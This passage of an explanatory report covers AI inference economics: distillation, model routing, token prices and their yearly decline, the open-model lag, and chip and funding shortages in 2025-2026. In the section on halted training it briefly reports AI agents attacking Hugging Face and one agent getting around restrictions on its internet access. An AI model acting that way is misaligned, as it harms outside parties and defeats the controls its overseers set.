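Distillation lets developers get some of the benefits of a very large model without paying to run it for every user. In the classic version, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that the larger one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. In another version, the larger model writes answers, the developer keeps the good ones, and the smaller model trains on them as text. This version also works for outsiders who can use the larger model only through an API.

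The savings can be especially large for skills that a small model would rarely discover alone. If a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning requires about 10,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. A larger model that solves half of these problems produces a correct solution every two attempts on average, and the small model can be trained on it. This is a good reason to expect many of the best cheap models to depend on expensive ones. The dependence can also be indirect, because developers use existing models to filter, rewrite or generate training text.

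When a larger model generates the training data for a small one, the small model's training compute is hard to define. Epoch AI asks whether it should include the larger model's training compute, but doesn't settle the question. Suppose the larger model took 1e26 FLOP to train and the small one took 3e24, about 33 times less. The small model's total rises to 1.03e26 FLOP if we include the larger model's compute, or to 1.3e25 if ten small models share that compute equally.

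Inference can also be the expensive step. A model can think for a long time about many problems, then a new model of similar size learns to produce the best answers directly, and the process repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop. Ruiloba Portilla takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and argues that falling inference costs make it more practical, though whether any company has made it work can't be determined from his data.

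Some evidence suggests that cheap models don't need a larger teacher. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares families of models in which each developer used one recipe at several sizes. It finds that newer recipes cut the compute needed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, by more than a factor of ten without distillation or artificial data. However, this is only one test, and a fairly easy one. The comment also lists among recent methods having a model rephrase the kind of data it was trained on, which brings back some of the dependence on another model. Ho and colleagues' statistics also suggest that a larger teacher isn't essential, since they barely changed when distilled models were included, though some distillation goes undisclosed.

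Small models could therefore keep getting cheaper for a while even if nobody trained a larger one. It is less clear whether they could keep catching up with the best models on difficult work, where a good teacher model saves the most compute.

### Choosing a model for each request

A company with both a large and a small model can use one for some requests and the other for the rest. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a family of models with a router, a program that sends ordinary prompts to a general model and harder ones to a "thinking" version.

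Suppose the large model costs 15 times as much per request as the small one. If the router sends 10% of requests to the large model, the average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 times that of the small model, which is 84% less than always using the large one. If the router is set more cautiously and sends 40% to the large model, the average rises to 6.6 times the small model's cost. The router has to estimate how hard a question is before either model has tried to answer it, and some hard questions look easy.

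The small model could instead try every request first and hand its failures to the large model. With the same numbers, this costs 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5, plus the cost of checking the answers. This approach works well for code with automatic tests, but a confident wrong answer to a legal question might go unnoticed.

A router should consider the type of task as well as its difficulty. The gpt-oss results suggest sending scientific programming to the larger model, while a customer-service task might do better with the small model and more time to think. But routing saves only inference compute, since the company still has to train the large model for the requests that need it.

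## What prices and scores of deployed models show

People who buy AI, like the companies that build it, must choose between large and small models. A price list shows what each token costs, but not how many tokens a task will take or how often the model will succeed. Companies also set prices partly for reasons unrelated to compute, which makes it harder to estimate a model's compute use from its price.

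### The models on sale in late 2026

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its new frontier model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work. These are list prices per million tokens, with two other models for comparison:

| Model | Input (text it reads) | Output (text it writes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
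| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives Astra's prices, and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* gives Sol's. Luna is a small model that OpenAI introduced in September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*.

OpenAI reports that Sol came within half a point of September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on Cognition's programming test FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's, so Sol must also have used about 20% fewer tokens, if the mix of input and output was similar. On LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, Sol beat Astra at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to advertise, and it still recommends Astra for the hardest projects.

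Independent tests of an earlier pair gave a more mixed result. When the frontier model GPT-6 Astra came out, it cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Artificial Analysis, which at the time scored both models at 61 on its Intelligence Index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra used fewer tokens on that index, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* notes that it still cost more to run because of its higher prices. On the Coding Agent Index, which tests longer programming jobs, Astra scored two points higher for about the same money, so it must have used roughly 60% fewer tokens. Astra was therefore slightly better value than Sol for programming, but worse value for the general questions on the Intelligence Index.

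Very small models still score much lower than larger ones on broad measures. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its mini version 148.7 and its nano version 146.2. The mini version came out seven months after the original GPT-5 and scored about a point lower than that model, though the uncertainty on each score is several points.

TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is more accurate than its other leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, on almost every test, at a lower token cost per task. Yet Anthropic recommends Opus for daily work and suggests bringing in Fable as an adviser when a task gets difficult. This advice is hard to explain if Fable is both better and cheaper for everything.

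Even the best models may not be good enough for a particular job. In November, Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

### From tokens to finished tasks

The cost of a finished task is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. An AI agent works in many short steps and sends the whole history of the job back to the model at each step, so most of the tokens in an attempt are text that the model has already read. The company that runs the model stores the results of its earlier calculations on that text and charges much less for this cached input.

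*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of several programming tasks at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. At low effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

Switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would cut an agent's bill by about 31% with the same mix of tokens. OpenAI lowered the main prices by only 20%, but it cut the price of cached input by 60%, to $0.40 per million tokens. OpenAI says the new Astra beat the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price cuts explain only part of that saving, so the new model must have used fewer than half as many tokens. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's test of long office assignments, it used only 22% fewer output tokens.

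OpenAI claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same list prices for input and output, so nearly all of the twentyfold difference must come from how many tokens each used and how much of the input was cached. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the comparison was uneven. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum effort and Astra at its "xhigh" setting. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used.

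Cheaper attempts can also cost more overall. In one task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given only the original description of a software bug fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Low effort saves money here only if an attempt costs less than about half as much as one at high effort and someone can cheaply tell which attempts failed.

Some models can't do a given task at any price. METR (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only for models that can reach it. Cost comparisons therefore leave out the work for which customers must buy the frontier model.

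### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Published estimates of the yearly fall in price range from less than twofold to 900-fold. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the price per token at a given score falls 50x a year, the median across several tests and score levels. Miessler, in *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, repeats this figure and one of 200x for the period after January 2024. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives the full range of Epoch AI's results as 9x to 900x. Epoch AI no longer considers the 50x estimate its best evidence. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI says the estimate doesn't account for reasoning models, which write many more tokens, and that developers may have trained their models on the test questions.

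Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the first problem by pricing whole tests. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider was charging. They then kept only the models that were better or cheaper than everything before them, and estimated how fast the price fell at a constant score:

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
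|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

The last interval includes the possibility that prices rose. How fast prices fell also depends on how good the model has to be. On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The price of an ability seems to fall fastest soon after the ability first appears.

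In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13x a year. Zhu describes the method as a search for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

Zhu's own estimate is much lower. He collected 21,024 list prices and placed the models on a single capability scale based on their test scores. He then fitted price as a function of capability and month to estimate how the price of a fixed level of capability changed over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7.

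Part of the difference arises because Zhu wanted an average over the whole market, as in official inflation statistics, and most models on sale are not the best value for anything. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the models in their data, the price decline they found on the science questions shrank from 5.3x to 3.8x. But even when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, prices fell only 1.6x to 2.3x a year. The levels he chose were ordinary or somewhat above average for early 2025, so this result fits the slower decline that Gundlach and colleagues found for lower scores.

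Customers may have done better than Zhu's average suggests. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Among these models, the price of a fixed capability fell about 7x when he counted every model equally and about 21x when he weighted them by use. The sample is small and unusual, but it shows how much the choice of models can matter.

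Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. The listings Zhu could follow from month to month became only 7% cheaper a year. Nearly all of the decline in the price of a given level of capability came from better models released at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. He found no decline from January to July 2026, before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of its predecessor.

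Zhu's estimate also depends on which tests define capability. Six of the ten tests that anchor his scale showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but in the version of his calculation that takes each capability score at face value, the yearly fall in price shrank from 2.4x to 1.5x. A price index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models as well as their order, and test scores measure the gaps less reliably than the order.

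Zhu couldn't establish whether completed tasks had become cheaper. A task gets cheaper only if the price per token falls faster than the number of tokens grows, so he needed to know how many tokens each model used in each month. Artificial Analysis had measured this only once, in the summer of 2026, and he had to apply the same numbers to earlier months. The price per task rose in one version of the calculation and fell in another, and neither result was distinguishable from no change. He withdrew the result on tasks that he had reported in an earlier version of the paper. He also can't use his data to test Epoch AI's 13x estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that estimate relies on.

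### Whether the newest abilities stay expensive

The best available performance got more expensive even as older abilities got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a test on the highest-scoring model rose by 3x to 18x a year. The estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the exact rates are unreliable. The increase itself is unsurprising, because record-setting models had become larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning.

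Some of the progress in scores came from spending more on each answer. On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software, where record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost.

Toby Ord thinks the cost of long outputs will become a lasting burden. He argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which somebody has to pay for every time. A company can't spread this cost over all its customers as it can with training. He also estimates that reinforcement learning takes far more compute than longer thinking to produce the same improvement. In graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about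 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference takes two successive hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

Epoch AI replies that two graphs with no numbers on their horizontal axes are weak evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at the time, since it was a small part of the cost of training. In a later study at much smaller scale, one method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from extra compute as another.

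Epoch AI's main objection is that the high cost doesn't last. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. By December GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly 5x a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5x to 10x a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

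Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord focuses mainly on new abilities and Epoch AI on existing ones. Suppose the cost of the newest ability rises tenfold each year, while the cost of every existing ability falls tenfold. A customer with $500 to spend must wait one year for an ability that launches at $5,000. The next year's ability launches at $50,000 and takes two years to become affordable, and the one after that takes three. This customer therefore gains a new ability only every second year. Each ability would eventually become affordable, but progress on a fixed budget would be half as fast as at the frontier, much as Gundlach and colleagues found on the science questions.

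A higher bill can also mean that the model did more work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that recent increases in compute use mostly reflect larger tasks, rather than more compute for the same task. The group estimates that frontier models do tasks at the limit of their time horizon, where they succeed half of the time, for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If the 3% is the cost of one attempt, a success costs about 6%, plus the time somebody spends finding the failures. Inference would still cost far less than human labour. If the share stays this low, cost will mainly be a problem for tasks that need many attempts or very high reliability.

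Epoch AI doubts that prices can keep falling so fast. Below some size, a model may not work well as a general agent, however well its developers train it. Small models that learned from larger ones also tend to be brittle and to do better on standard tests than in other uses, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

### How far behind open models and gaming cards are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't raise the price later or take it away. From January to May 2026, the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the capabilities index, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate of the gap was three months and 7 points.

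The four-month lag makes open models seem closer to the best closed models than the 8-point gap does. The lag counts the time since a closed model first reached the same score, and the best closed model may have moved well ahead since then. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

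Open models lag further behind on tests that developers are less likely to have prepared for. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Some of this difference could come from outside companies hosting the open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

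These delays haven't stopped people from using open models for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, despite the excitement about it. They think the open models of summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic built its business on. The lag could grow again if closed developers make their models harder to learn from. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its protections against distillation.

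The largest open models need several data-centre chips, so the lag on a single gaming card is longer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 17.5 GB, which fits in the 24 GB of an RTX 4090. It scores 144.9 in Epoch AI's data, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a year earlier (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3), so near-frontier performance took 10 to 12 months to reach a gaming card. The best closed model from February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored almost 12 points higher than Qwen.

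This estimate is probably a little optimistic. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, and the 4-bit version may be worse. Long documents would also use up the card's remaining memory. The uncertainty in the score alone means the lag could be as short as six months or longer than a year.

### Why prices are a poor measure of compute

Prices of frontier models probably don't follow compute closely. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost about $10 for input and $50 for output, and their successors both cost $8 and $40. Models with different designs would rarely need exactly the same chip time, so it's much more likely that the companies watched each other's prices.

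Faster service also costs more. Fable's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, according to Business Today. The model presumably does about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but a chip can serve fewer people at once when responses must be fast. In comments on *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, one researcher accepts that many providers set their prices for fast service and hopes that using the cheapest provider reduces the problem.

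Miessler argues that AI is cheap because investors are paying for part of it. He cites a projection that OpenAI would burn through $115 billion by 2029, compared with revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. But a company that spends heavily on research can lose money overall even if it charges more for tokens than they cost to produce. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI credits the low prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to better caching and more efficient inference. Without the company's accounts for each model, outsiders can't tell how much of a price cut comes from efficiency and how much from a smaller profit or a larger loss.

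Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking only at open models. Several companies can sell the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a given score with open models fell by about 4.6x a year on both the science and the mathematics test. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.2 for better algorithms, including better data and training. The comparison also suggests that, on a logarithmic scale, more than half of the fall in price for all models on the mathematics test came from the same progress that open models made, and much of the rest from shrinking profit margins.

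This is the most useful price-based estimate of efficiency, but its intervals run from about 1.4x to 8x a year, and it covers only the cost of running models, not the cost of developing them.

A model's price can rise even as the compute needed to run it falls, because a company can charge more when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay and move everyone else to smaller ones. Those users might not lose much, because small models are improving quickly. The higher price of frontier models would reflect the chip shortage, not a loss of efficiency.

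## What shortages of chips and money did to AI companies in 2025 and 2026

A chip shortage pushed up rents quickly in early 2026. The hourly rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 in February to $4.08 in April. These figures are from the data provider Ornn, as reported in *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. A company without enough chips has to give up training, experiments, products or some of its users' requests. In the cases that became public that spring, companies mostly gave up products and users.

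### Products and users in the spring of 2026

AI agents caused much of the rise in demand. Traffic on OpenAI's API grew 2.5-fold between October 2025 and late March. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Supply couldn't grow that fast. The head of Vultr, a company that rents out chips, said customers had already claimed all the electricity available through 2026. The Irish Times' *Oracle move opens questions for AI's investment boom* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle had postponed some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of workers and materials.

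OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) gives 26 April as the end date for the app and September for the API. OpenAI would presumably have kept Sora running if it had earned enough, so the closure was probably due as much to Sora's insufficient revenue as to the compute shortage.

Anthropic kept its products but gave customers poor service. Its API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, or about 23 hours of failures. At the 99.99% that software companies usually promise, failures would have totaled 13 minutes. Anthropic also tightened usage limits on weekday mornings, California time, and at least one business customer, the software company Retool, moved its agent to OpenAI's model. According to Second Thoughts, botched attempts to save compute made Claude Code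 worse at least three times, once for more than a month. GitHub and the coding tool Windsurf also introduced limits.

Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took about two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while customers were hitting their usage limits. Anthropic may have cut back on research too, but nobody outside the company knows how much it had planned to do.

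Some other companies had spare chips. xAI, by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre, and in May Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided against it, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

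### Research that lost its chips

By the autumn, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more than a year earlier. This was unusual because the chip was introduced in 2022, and computers normally lose value as they age. Such an increase would raise the cost of a GPT-4-sized training run from $32 million to $51 million. But if better algorithms triple efficiency each year, five months of progress would offset the increase.

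The shortage also affected research at Google, which has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the normal process for allocating compute, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. These accounts are mostly anonymous, but they are the clearest evidence that experiments at a leading company went short of compute.

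Small companies had trouble getting chips at all. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator wanted 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. If those were H100s at 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 2e23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the estimate for GPT-4, and cost about half a million dollars at $3 per GPU-hour. The contract terms were probably a bigger problem than the price. Cloud companies had started to require contracts of several years, often with up to 30% paid in advance, and the start-up needed the GPUs for only two months.

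We know about this run only because somebody mentioned it to a journalist. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in the spring that the company was making "very tough trades" about what not to pursue, but the reports don't list what it gave up. Users complain in public when a company closes an app, but outsiders usually don't find out about a training run that never starts, so the public record probably makes research look better protected than it was. Released models are also weak evidence of a shortage, because a developer may choose a smaller run for other reasons, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

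Some training also stopped in 2026 for reasons unrelated to chips. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Both companies had the chips but chose not to use them for this work, so a model's delay in the second half of 2026 is poor evidence of a compute shortage.

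### Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese companies have been short of chips for longer because the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, which has slower connections between chips, to comply with those rules, but the US government banned its sale to China too in October 2023.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. The model's technical report from December 2024 gives a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3e24 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, which took roughly 12 times as much compute as V3 by Epoch AI's estimate.

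DeepSeek combined several ways of saving compute and memory:

- a mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters in total
- 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training
- a compressed record of the text the model has already read, which takes up less memory
- a rule that each token could use experts on at most four machines, to reduce traffic over the slow connections

The last of these is a direct response to weak hardware. The others would have saved money even with unlimited H100s, so DeepSeek might have used them anyway. The $5.6 million also leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up about the same share of R&D compute spending as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the compute used to develop V3 cost between $25 million and $46 million.

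DeepSeek's own statements don't support the idea that scarcity had made it more efficient than its American rivals. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, before the release of V3, its founder Liang Wenfeng said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He guessed that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their methods and data were each about half as efficient. According to DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2, the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and it needs longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

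The shortages also hurt users. Bloomberg reported that in February 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 became very popular, the company stopped selling new API credit for almost three weeks because it was short of servers.

The export controls are an imperfect test of how a chip shortage affects AI developers, because Chinese developers had bought chips before the rules took effect, could rent others abroad, and may have trained on the outputs of American models. The best open models, many of them Chinese, were still only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so a developer doesn't need as many chips as OpenAI to stay fairly close. But we can't tell whether DeepSeek would have caught up, or taken the lead, with ten times the hardware.

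### When lenders became more selective

As late as June 2026, borrowing for data centres was getting cheaper. Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave is the best known of the "neoclouds", young companies that buy AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rent them out.

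By mid-October, investors wanted yields of 15% to 16% on some of CoreWeave's bonds, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Private credit roundup*. CoreWeave had sold bonds in the spring at under 10%. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that the company's bonds due in 2032 fell from 100 cents on the dollar to 75. A November Barron's column in Mint gives a price of 67 cents for debt due in 2033, but that debt is convertible into shares, so its price also reflects CoreWeave's share price, which had nearly halved.

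CoreWeave's accounts show why people are worried. In the third quarter, it paid $846 million in net interest but earned $207 million from operations. Over nine months, it invested $23.6 billion but generated $5.6 billion in cash from operations, so it had to get the other $18 billion elsewhere.

The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* cites a 60% chance that CoreWeave will default, calculated from the price of insuring its debt. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the risk. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

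High interest rates raise the cost of compute. Suppose a chip and its share of the data centre cost $50,000. At 6% interest, the owner pays 34 cents in interest for every hour of the year, and at 16% it pays 91 cents. CoreWeave decided not to sell more unsecured bonds at such rates. ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) reports that the company turned to other loans, its own cash flow and about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits. Prepayments leave customers to raise the money, and those customers include OpenAI, which relies heavily on rented computing time and investors' money.

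Other neoclouds also had trouble raising money. Arkady Volozh, who runs Nebius, called some sources of capital "temporarily closed", though only the Barron's column reports this. In Australia, Firmus withdrew a $5 billion share offering in October. Fund managers in The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* partly blamed Firmus itself, which had asked for nearly three times its August valuation with only two data centres in operation. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus shelves IPO, eyes private funding* reports that the money would have bought GPUs for a data centre in Indonesia. This is the most specific case of a funding problem holding up a purchase of chips, but Firmus could still buy them with private money.

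Larger companies could still borrow. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in late October, its first US bond sale since 2017, and received orders for $115 billion. Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia report in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* that large cloud companies and data-centre developers had already raised over $313 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2026, almost three times the total for 2025.

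In November, Oracle raised $10 billion from bonds and $10 billion from new shares. It had to sell the shares 11.2% below the previous closing price, according to Business Standard's *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales*. Oracle already owed $125 billion, nearly twice its yearly revenue, and its debt was rated one step above junk. Even so, orders for the bonds peaked at $38 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*.

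By early December, CoreWeave could borrow cheaply only with collateral. It found plenty of lenders for a $4.35 billion loan secured on chips that serve a contract with Meta, while its unsecured bonds briefly yielded close to 18%, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, an article on a German investor site.

| Debt | What investors received or demanded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, 40-year bonds | 1.05 percentage points above US government bonds |
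| Oracle, 20-year bonds | 3.35 points above US government bonds |
| CoreWeave, loan secured on chips for Meta | about 3 points above a benchmark rate |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds due in 2031 | a total yield of up to 18% |

Lenders would still finance chips that a rich customer had promised to rent. The shortage of money mainly affected companies that wanted to build before finding customers. It may also limit later construction, because Oracle promised investors that it would raise no more than this $20 billion for AI through its 2030 financial year. Local opposition to data centres, which featured heavily in the November US elections, could slow construction even where there is money for it.

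### Unsold chips in November

While some companies struggled to pay for more chips, others had too many. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* quotes one executive as saying that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. It also reports that at a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

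The earlier shortage helped create this surplus. Companies had signed contracts for more compute than they needed because they feared running out, and some start-ups had expected customers who never came. Part of the demand in the spring and summer was therefore a kind of hoarding, and high rents probably made the amount of compute people were ready to use look larger than it was.

Sources disagree about how far prices fell. Ornn's hourly rate for the B200, a Blackwell chip, dropped only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, TechCrunch found that three price indices had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some companies had more chips than they needed while others still wanted them. But the same article mentions data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp in which spending on AI had stopped growing, partly because customers didn't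 use enough extra tokens to make up for lower token prices.

Anthropic's position had apparently changed too. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a report that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX also cut its Blackwell price for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Even $10 is more than twice April's $4.08, though the two figures may cover different chips and services. Musk had said a week earlier that Anthropic would probably keep renting and might want far more, so Anthropic may just have preferred newer chips.

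### OpenAI's need for cash

OpenAI has the largest gap between its plans and its income. In September it forecast $840 billion in revenue and $856 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure for 2026 to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports a further $262 billion in other costs, which brings the shortfall to $278 billion. Alphabet expected to invest up to $200 billion in 2026 alone, but it can pay for much of that from its other businesses.

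OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to $105 billion, as CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) attributes this to a weak reception for GPT-6.2.

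Investors have also become more cautious. OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. It also put off selling shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave AI safety as the reason, but some experts suspect OpenAI was worried about how the stock market would value its losses.

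None of this forced OpenAI to stop training in 2026. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last about three years at the rate of spending expected for 2027 if all of it is available. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, so investors haven't abandoned AI developers in general. The strain on OpenAI would come later, because it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and needs its revenue to grow quickly to pay for it.

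## Forecasts of how a recession or funding squeeze would delay frontier models

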